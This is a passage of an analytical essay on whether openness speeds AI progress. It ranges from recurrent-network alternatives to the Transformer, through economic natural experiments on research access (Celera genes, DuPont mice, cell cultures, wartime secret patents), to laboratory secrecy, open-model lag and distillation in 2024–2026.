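An LSTM's update is more complicated, so its steps don't merge like this. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) still found a way to train LSTMs in parallel. Their program guesses every state in the sequence at once, replaces the update with a straight-line approximation near each guess, and solves the simplified problem by merging steps. It repeats this from the improved guesses, and three rounds were enough. This was up to 665 times faster than going word by word. They trained models with about 7 billion weights and compared their perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Their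 modified LSTM scored 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a later version of Mamba.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, between the Transformer and xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that also trains in parallel. It covers 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. For the same computation, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer throughout. The team had an interest in this result, because it includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and some of its members work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The Transformers in the study also used the 2023 Llama 2 design, and newer Transformer designs may do better.

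Their largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations, more than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. At that scale, the old LSTM would supposedly need hundreds of times as much computation as a Transformer, but a modern recurrent network needs slightly less than a Transformer. Much of the estimated gain must therefore reflect how poor recurrent networks were in 2017, and researchers without attention could eventually have closed the gap by improving them.

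But even with a low average loss, a recurrent network cannot look up one particular earlier word, such as a name or a number, as attention can, because its state has a fixed size. Many developers now build hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with some attention. Examples from 2026 include Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid, both cited in *HydraHead* (2026). The Gated Delta Networks behind part of Kimi K3's design also keep a recurrent state.

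Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, surveyed 59 releases from 14 model families, along with 11 of the best open-weight models available in September. They found that hybrids, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, were becoming more common, but that developers had not settled on one design. The leading models could still look up individual earlier tokens. The Alibaba survey does not try to show which design is best, and it covers only models whose developers have described them publicly. Recurrent layers are now often combined with attention, but strong models without any attention remain rare.

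All these substitutes came from people who knew the Transformer well. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a Transformer with their recurrent networks. xLSTM alternates two kinds of layer, much as a Transformer does. The developers also had the Transformer's scores to aim for and years of experience in training very large models. Their results show that other designs can do most of what the Transformer does, but we can't tell from them when anyone would have found those designs without it.

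Without the Transformer, a recurrent network that could be trained in parallel could have arrived fairly soon. Computer scientists had known how to merge steps in parallel since at least the 1980s, and Danieli and colleagues cite a 2018 paper that had already simplified the LSTM in a similar way to make it faster. Many more people would also have been working on the problem. But Mamba did not appear until more than six years after the Transformer, even though it was clear by then what parallel training made possible.

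Forethought argues that nobody could have missed the Transformer for long, because its advantage grows with computation. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might have been 100 times better than an LSTM, so anyone who tried the idea would have noticed. This is plausible if computation had kept growing. But the gain is modest in a small experiment, and a poor first attempt could easily have hidden it. A group would have needed a large training run to see how much the idea helped, and without the Transformer it would have had less reason to pay for such a run.

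## Natural experiments on access and secrecy in other sciences

AI has few natural experiments on access to research. The TensorFlow launch and PyTorch's move to a foundation came closest, but neither allowed a comparison between researchers with access to a tool and researchers without it. Economists have made that comparison for genes, laboratory mice, cell cultures and wartime patents.

### What openness adds, and what it may take away

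Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so publishing it lets others build on it at almost no extra cost. But finding the idea may have been expensive, and a company that has to share its results with rivals immediately may decide that the research isn't worth paying for. Economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter therefore think society has to accept some monopoly profit to get private research.

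The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), knew of no earlier academic work that applied this trade-off to AI. He expected the release of existing work to spread current techniques only slightly faster, because so much was already public. The longer-term effect depends on whether companies would keep investing, and Bostrom gives several reasons why they might. Rivals need time to copy an idea, so its originator gets a head start. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company, for example, can profit from using a new technique on its own ore even if others copy it. And talented young researchers want to build a reputation, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

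Bostrom distinguishes a rule that pushes every developer towards openness from one laboratory's decision to share more than is profitable. A rule lowers every developer's expected profits, and he could not tell whether it would speed up or slow down progress. When one laboratory opens up by choice, its rivals can still hope for exclusive profits, so he thought faster progress was plausible, especially from theoretical work. He still had a doubt, because in a 2003 economic model a philanthropist's free inventions can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. Overall, he expected small increases in openness to have at most a "modest influence" on the speed of AI development. The field already published most of its work when he wrote, so his estimate does not cover a change as large as keeping all of it secret.

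As a rough calculation, suppose that progress is proportional to the amount of research multiplied by the amount of later work that each result supports. If openness raises the later work per result by 30 per cent, it speeds up progress as long as it cuts the amount of research by less than 1 − 1/1.3, or 23 per cent. The natural experiments mostly measure the later work per result. They start from results that already existed, so they provide much less evidence on how many results companies would have paid for.

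### Genes under Celera's terms

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new human DNA sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome within three years and published an incomplete draft in 2001. About 6 per cent of human genes (1,682 of 27,882) were then available only from Celera. The public project was expected to sequence them by 2003. Until then, academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research but could not pass it on. Drug companies paid between 5 and 15 million dollars a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

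Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, counted the later papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. After adjusting for how much scientists had already written about each gene, Williams found a shortfall of 20 to 30 per cent for Celera's genes.

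She then followed the same genes over time. The number of papers about a gene rose in the first year after it left Celera's control and stayed at the higher level. There was no sudden burst, as there would have been if researchers had been holding back finished work until the restriction ended.

Her best comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature on a gene did not predict which year. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon converged, but scientists knew less about the genes Celera had held for the extra year through the end of the data. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of restriction.

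These losses are surprisingly large for such mild terms. Williams suspects that bargaining was the obstacle, because companies usually negotiated a licence only after paying for the research, when Celera could demand more.

Her figures do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera appeared, a change many observers credit to the competition. If the hope of profit brought Celera in, faster sequencing may have been worth more than the research its terms discouraged. The figures may also overstate the loss to genetics as a whole, because a scientist who avoided a Celera gene could have studied another one instead.

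Later work on gene patents found much less harm. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly decides who gets a patent. They found no important effect on later research or tests with either method. One possible reason is that a patent application makes the invention public, whereas Celera's contracts stopped people from sharing the data.

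### Engineered mice and cell cultures

In the 1990s, biologists could use several patented methods to make mice for research on cancer and other diseases. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on "knock-out" mice, which lack a chosen gene, but DuPont enforced its rights over two other kinds, Onco and Cre-lox mice. It required annual progress reports, limited the informal exchange of mice between laboratories and claimed a share of the revenue from any resulting product. Breeding a new kind of mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics obtain Onco and Cre-lox mice with a one-page form and a small fee.

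Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) used these agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics*. They linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them, then counted how often later papers cited them. They used knock-out mice as the main comparison because access to those did not change. Williams reports that an early version of the study found a 20 to 40 per cent increase in citations. In the 2016 paper, the estimated increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after a short transition and 43 per cent in later years. Only 130 of the 2,171 kinds were DuPont mice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

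The new citations came mostly from researchers who had not worked with that mouse before, and they also took the work in new directions. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes measuring this by counting subject keywords that had never appeared in earlier papers citing the same mouse. New keywords normally become rarer as a mouse gets older, as they did for knock-out mice, but they increased for DuPont's mice after the agreements. A laboratory probably won't accept a costly licence to pursue a speculative idea, though it may if it already knows the mouse will be useful.

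In the mouse study, Aghion and colleagues also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after access opened. This is some evidence that open access does not weaken the incentive to invent at universities, where researchers are rewarded for publishing. It is weaker evidence about companies that rely on selling what they invent.

The largest estimates come from cell cultures and other living materials. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied transfers of whole collections to the American Type Culture Collection, which checks and preserves biological materials and supplies them to any qualified laboratory. The collections moved for reasons unrelated to how much scientists were using them. Citations to the 108 papers that described the materials rose by 57 to 135 per cent relative to 108 similar papers, depending on the method. The increase was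 about 40 per cent soon after the transfer and more than 125 per cent ten years later.

Selection was strong here too. In one version of the analysis, papers whose materials ended up at the centre had 112 per cent more citations than similar papers, apart from any effect of the transfer. To test whether scientists were just switching between materials, Furman and Stern checked closely related papers by the same authors, and citations to those rose too. Scientists could still have switched from other laboratories' materials.

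The centre not only makes cell cultures easier to obtain but also tests the ones it supplies. Cultures often become contaminated, and a researcher who gets one from a colleague may spend months studying the wrong cells. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116 per cent for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70 per cent for those in leading ones. Testing may explain the difference, since readers had more reason to doubt papers in lesser-known journals.

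### Secret patents and wartime science

The US patent office imposed a much harsher restriction during the Second World War. It ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications, roughly one in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. Anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

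Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for long periods, at least when these came from firms outside the war research effort. He attributes this to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, used an earlier draft of his work in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) to report that secret patents filed in 1945 had 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had typically stayed secret for much longer. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

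Secrecy also affected what companies chose to invent. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Large firms were less affected. Secrecy orders suspended patents as well as publication, so the firms that received them also lost their exclusive rights. Their reaction supports the argument that companies invest less where they cannot expect to profit.

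Some legal scholars doubt that publishing patents matters much, because lawyers write them to disclose as little as possible and the same information is often available elsewhere. The wartime secrecy orders banned every form of disclosure, not only patent publication, and they seem to have worked. Gross traced new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and found few of them in other patents or the wider literature until the war ended. This does not rule out rediscovery, because an outsider who reinvented something and applied for a patent could have received a secrecy order too.

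Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021) studied a wartime programme in which the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books. This made the books cheaper, and researchers then cited them more relative to Swiss books, which the programme did not cover. Biasi and Moser attribute the increase to the lower prices, which allowed scientists at less wealthy institutions to use the books in new research.

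After 1914, the First World War and a later boycott created a natural experiment on whole scientific communities by cutting scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research then published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work than those who had relied on research from home.

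### How large, how lasting, and for whom

If Celera's terms cut later work by 20 to 30 per cent, removing them should raise it by 25 to 43 per cent, because the increase is measured from a lower base. This range is very close to the estimates for mice.

| Study | Change in access | Effect on later work | Effect over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Celera restricts genes | 20–30% less | Yearly output recovers, lost knowledge does not |
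| Sampat and Williams | Patents on genes | No important effect | – |
| Aghion and colleagues | DuPont's mice open to academics | 20–40% more in an early version | Grows |
| Furman and Stern | Cultures move to a public centre | 57–135% more | Grows for ten years |
| Gross | Secrecy orders on patents | About 15% between 1940 and 1945 filings | Firms' patenting shifts until at least 1960 |

Lifting restrictions on access alone seems to increase follow-on work by roughly 25 to 40 percent, as a central estimate. The higher figures for cell cultures include the benefit of testing, and the result for gene patents shows that some legal restrictions hardly matter. None of the benefits faded after access opened, which is what we would expect if each new user also produces results for others to build on.

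Newcomers gained most from the mice. Cell cultures also attracted newcomers, with the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rising by 98 per cent. The evidence on poorer institutions is more mixed. They benefited from cheap German books, but Furman and Stern found no significant difference between the 50 leading American universities and the rest. Unlike books, cell cultures are useful only in a well-equipped laboratory. Ahmed and Wahed's results suggest that the cost of GPUs may similarly limit who benefits from open AI research.

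### From mice to models

Withholding a release in AI may do less damage than these figures suggest, because AI methods are easier to recreate than mice. A biologist who was refused a mouse needed at least 18 months to breed one. A programmer who lacks the code for a paper can often rewrite it, as Edward Raff did for most of the papers he tried, and even a hint that a method works helps rivals narrow their search. Software also costs nothing to copy, so a single leak can supply everyone. Trained weights are harder to replace, as the mice were, because anyone without them has to pay for another training run.

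But free copying also makes openness more valuable. The culture centre charged an average of 223 dollars for each of the materials in Furman and Stern's study and had to ship them, while anyone with an internet connection could download TensorFlow the day it came out.

The speed of AI research is a stronger reason to expect larger effects, because a fixed delay holds back more progress when each advance quickly leads to another. If Google and OpenAI had each kept their discoveries private for two years, about as long as Celera held some of its genes, OpenAI would have learned of the Transformer in June 2019. If it had still taken a year to build GPT, it would have finished in June 2020. Google would have learned of GPT in June 2022 and finished BERT that October, four years late. Rediscovery would probably have shortened that delay, and Google might not have needed GPT to build BERT. But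 an AI system that combines many groups' ideas could be held up several times, while a geneticist waiting for one of Celera's genes waited only once.

The restrictions in the biological natural experiments also affected only a small part of each field. Scientists who could not get one of DuPont's mice still had journals, colleagues and thousands of other mice. The break in communication after 1914 is closer to a closed field, although scientists could still read work from their own side. Bostrom argues that in a completely closed field, a group twice as large would have more than twice the chance of succeeding first. By that argument, the newcomers who did so much with the open mice would have had very little chance in such a field.

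## What happened to progress when laboratories published less

Since 2019 the leading AI laboratories have gradually stopped explaining how they build their best models. This is the closest AI has come to an experiment in closing the whole field, but it is a poor experiment because the laboratories became less open at different times and to different degrees, and much else changed in the same years.

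### How the laboratories closed

OpenAI took an early step toward publishing less with GPT-2, the successor to GPT. In February 2019 it published a paper on the model but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Other researchers could read about the design from the start and had to wait only for the weights.

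OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Its March 2023 report gave the model's test scores but left out its size, architecture, training method, data, hardware and computation, citing competition and safety. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* connects OpenAI's growing secrecy with its costs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had shown how reliably larger training runs improved language models, and the need for more computation led the company to take billions of dollars from Microsoft.

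Google DeepMind followed two years later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had embargoed some papers for six months and required several approvals before publication. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look weak. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research.

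By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Both companies also have models that nobody outside can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes staff who doubt that the strongest of these models can ever be released.

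The field as a whole did not close, however, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies kept publishing weights and papers. Meta was less consistent. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but in April 2026 the company released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights.

### Fewer company papers, or only fewer important ones?

The change looks less dramatic in counts of papers than in these announcements. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. But the conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014, so companies could have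 published more papers even as their share fell.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise found that the share of papers funded by large technology companies declined after 2020. It suggests that companies were moving from conferences to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. The growth in company preprints is consistent with this. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), the number of AI preprints written entirely by company researchers rose by 13, 48, 56 and 36 per cent in the four years from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 3.6 times the 2021 number. Up to 2024, company preprints grew almost exactly as fast as all AI preprints.

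Company papers even became better documented. Coakley and colleagues checked whether each paper mentioned details such as public code, public data and the hardware used. University papers did better until 2017, and papers with industry authors have done better since. The researchers suggest that the company papers that remain may be academic in character, and that companies may share code mostly when it no longer gives them an advantage.

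The main weakness of counting papers is that it gives the Transformer paper the same weight as a small improvement to an image classifier. A laboratory could double its output while withholding the three papers its rivals most want to read, and it would appear to have become more open.

Newer AI companies publish very little. *More Than Half of AI Start-ups Have Never Published a Research Paper* (Xu Yue, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues, who looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than a billion dollars at some time between 1998 and 2025. Over half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The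 study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work.

### The pace since GPT-4

AI progress sped up after 2023, when it should have slowed if openness were its main driver. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can still compare models once older tests become too easy. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, thirteen months after the GPT-4 report. It also found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

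From September 2024, the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. At the earlier rate, five points would take about four months.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic, one of the closed laboratories. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So at least one leading laboratory believes that publishing its methods would still help its rivals.

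These figures count against a prediction made when the DeepMind embargo became known. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the restrictions would hinder technological advances. The best models have improved quickly since then, though they might have improved faster without the embargo. Abildgaard was also thinking of releases such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and an index of language models would not measure its value to biologists.

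### What else was speeding it up

Increased spending is the obvious rival explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. If chips alone explained the acceleration, secrecy could have slowed the flow of ideas without anyone noticing, which would help defenders of openness make their case.

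But laboratories that publish little have evidently kept finding better methods, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that progress depends on openness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* had earlier estimated from public data that developers needed about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability.

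However, more spending can also produce better methods. Laboratories use most of their computation on experiments, and Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with thousands of employees and a shared code base also gives its staff much of what researchers once got from the open literature, because they can read one another's results, rerun the code and build on it the same day. The closed laboratories of 2026 are therefore very different from what a closed field of small groups would have been in 2012.

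It is harder to tell when AI began to help with research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several possible causes other than AI assistance for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have just caught up, or it might have brought forward future gains with an unusually large training run. Todd doubted that more productive researchers were the explanation. METR, which had access to internal data, later gave AI assistance much more of the credit.

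The laboratories could still use PyTorch, the Transformer and everything else already published, and they still read new papers from academics and Chinese competitors. If a laboratory stops publishing, its rivals lose access only to its new ideas, and the effect may take years to show. Rapid progress may also have led companies to publish less, because it made their results more valuable and gave them more reason to hide them.

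A rough calculation shows how much secrecy could have slowed progress without being detected. Suppose that progress after April 2024 was 1.9 times as fast as before, and that secrecy cut it by 20 per cent, the lower end of what Williams found for genes under Celera's restrictions. Other causes must then have made progress 1.9/0.8, or about 2.4, times as fast, compared with 1.9 times if secrecy had no effect. Nobody can measure the effects of money, chips and AI assistance well enough to tell which figure is right.

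Secrecy makes that measurement less accurate. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If these overestimates have grown as companies disclosed less, outsiders have been attributing to computation some gains that came from better methods.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. Earlier models began their answers at once, whereas o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI did disclose that the method used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from the results, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to keep its competitive advantage.

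Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cite as earlier hints an OpenAI paper on rewarding the steps of a solution and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a specialist in programs that plan ahead. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, four months after o1's debut, it published R1's weights and a paper explaining the method. Its researchers had started with an ordinary language model and given it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. A correct answer earned a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a smaller reward for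 following the required format). The researchers then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in a group of four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive scores and less likely to write those with negative scores. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, this procedure alone raised the model's score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. R1 itself, which had extra stages of training, scored 79.8 per cent.

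DeepSeek had published this way of scoring answers, an important part of R1's method, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so R1 was not simply a copy of o1. But o1 gave DeepSeek good reason to expect that large-scale reinforcement learning would work well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories followed o1 within months, some with much less computation. It estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1.

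OpenAI's lead was probably longer than four months. Cloutier and colleagues tested the models of the period on the same set of benchmarks and found R1 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview of o1. By then OpenAI and Google had better reasoning models, so DeepSeek had matched the work OpenAI originally kept secret but had not caught up with the leading laboratories.

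A laboratory with enough chips and good researchers could work out roughly what OpenAI had done, but most groups could not, so publication made a greater difference to them. R1's paper gave them the method, and its weights gave them a model to learn from. DeepSeek trained smaller public models on R1's answers, and one with 14 billion weights scored 69.7 per cent on AIME. Baidu cited DeepSeek's influence when it dropped its commitment to closed models. Without an open competitor, OpenAI's idea would still have reached a handful of rivals quickly, but it might not have spread further.

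### How far behind the open models are

The open–closed lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed one, extends this comparison to the whole field. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the closed record was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule favours open models, and when the researchers instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

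Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, reached a similar figure from METR's data on task length. The longest tasks that closed models could manage were 1.74 times as long as those that open models could manage, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore:

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

The two sources disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months for the period up to October 2025, so by its measure the gap had widened slightly. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found that the open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. Cloutier and colleagues also think open models are catching up sooner. They estimate that an open model took 8.5 months to pass OpenAI's o1, but 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2.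 They say the time has halved with each generation, but they have only three generations, and they chose the starting model of each with hindsight.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on narrower and more demanding tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute estimates the lag for cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compared results on benchmarks with public questions and benchmarks with private ones, and found that open models did noticeably worse on the private ones. Their developers may have tuned them to the public tests. By contrast, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind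 is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, one general index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agents' work, such as programming | 4.8 and 6 |
| Semafor | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 |
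| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

All of these measurements start when a company releases a closed model, but the company knew the model's methods before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Fable 5, they put the delay at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If we add those 114 days to a lag of four months, an open model catches up about eight months after the closed one finished training. The measurements also leave out models that companies never release.

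The lag also reflects training time and access to chips, not only secrecy. A rival that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need time to train its own, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's illustration. Companies with fewer chips may lag even when they know exactly what to do. The Chinese developers of most leading open models have far less computing power than the American laboratories, so some of the lag would remain even if every laboratory published everything.

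### How methods get out

Researchers take knowledge and skills with them when they change jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such people offer more than papers or code contain, because they know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and they attract other researchers. Much of that was never in published papers, so staff moves are only partly a substitute for publication. These moves also tend to benefit the laboratories that can pay most.

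A company can also learn from a rival's model by distillation, or training its own model on the rival model's answers. This transfers some of the rival model's ability without explaining how the rival achieved it. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from exchanges with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that somebody prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what made it work so well.

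Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the computation needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, though the saving is hard to estimate. The gains can be far larger on a single benchmark, but a student model may then do well on that test and poorly elsewhere. Very small models also cannot learn everything from a larger one. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 per cent on AIME after training on R1's answers. To build a strong reasoning model, a company still has to let it learn from its own attempts.

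Researchers can sometimes reproduce a result knowing little more than that it works. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had made little information public. Outsiders can also learn details from products. They have inferred from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that these have several times fewer weights than the full versions. Rivals can combine such clues with published research and test the most likely explanations.

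That testing takes a lot of computation, which is probably the clearest sign of secrecy's effect. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. Some of those experiments explore new ideas, but others must repeat work that an American laboratory has already done and not published. This duplication does not necessarily slow the leading laboratory, but it takes up chips and researchers' time that the rest of the field could have spent on something new.

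Most of these routes work only if the public can use the product. If a company kept its best models for its own staff, rivals could still hire its researchers, but they would have nothing to distil or examine and might not learn that a method had worked. The short lags of 2026 may therefore lengthen if the laboratories Mills describes decide not to release their strongest models.

### Recht's objection, and the laboratories' reasons

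The laboratories have fairly consistently said that they withhold their work to keep an advantage over competitors and because they worry about what others might do with the most capable systems. Publishing also earns them little. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, contrasts AI companies with drug companies, which can publish their findings and still rely on patents. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta regards the Transformer paper as a cautionary tale, since nobody paid Google for the technology despite its patents.

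In *The World Is Something We Make*, Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) takes up Donoho's argument for shared data, code and contests, and says that language models reversed the practice. He says companies first hid their training data because they had acquired it illegally, which they deny, and then used competition and safety as excuses to withhold the rest. Yet he also writes that machine learning is now more amazing than he had imagined possible. He is less concerned with how fast the best models improve than with who can take part. Outside the large companies, he says, "small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact".

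That last claim is too strong. Kimi K3's design drew on recent academic research, and Epoch AI observes that the large laboratories still follow the academic literature. But a university group can rarely find out whether a large laboratory has used its idea, or test the idea at the scale such a laboratory can. Recht is right that this differs from 2013, when a consultancy could enter the ImageNet contest and beat AlexNet.

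Recht wants the data, code and whole training process to be public as well as the weights. He compares open weights alone to a program that people can run but not read. He predicts that if researchers had a fully open model as good as Opus 4.5, they would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, that would take almost four years. He bases the figure on DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train networks quickly and cheaply, where people were speeding up much smaller models from a less efficient starting point. The prediction seems very optimistic for a model that large companies have already spent heavily to optimise.

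His colleague Shreeharsh Kelkar doubts that supporters of open AI agree on what it is for. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Kelkar (2026) recalls that the free-software movement set out to give computer users control over their machines but ended up mainly helping programmers. People who want cheap competition for the closed laboratories already have it in open weights. Those who want outsiders to improve the training methods need much more, and Recht says computing power is the hardest thing to find. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, so Recht's prediction has not been tested on any of them.
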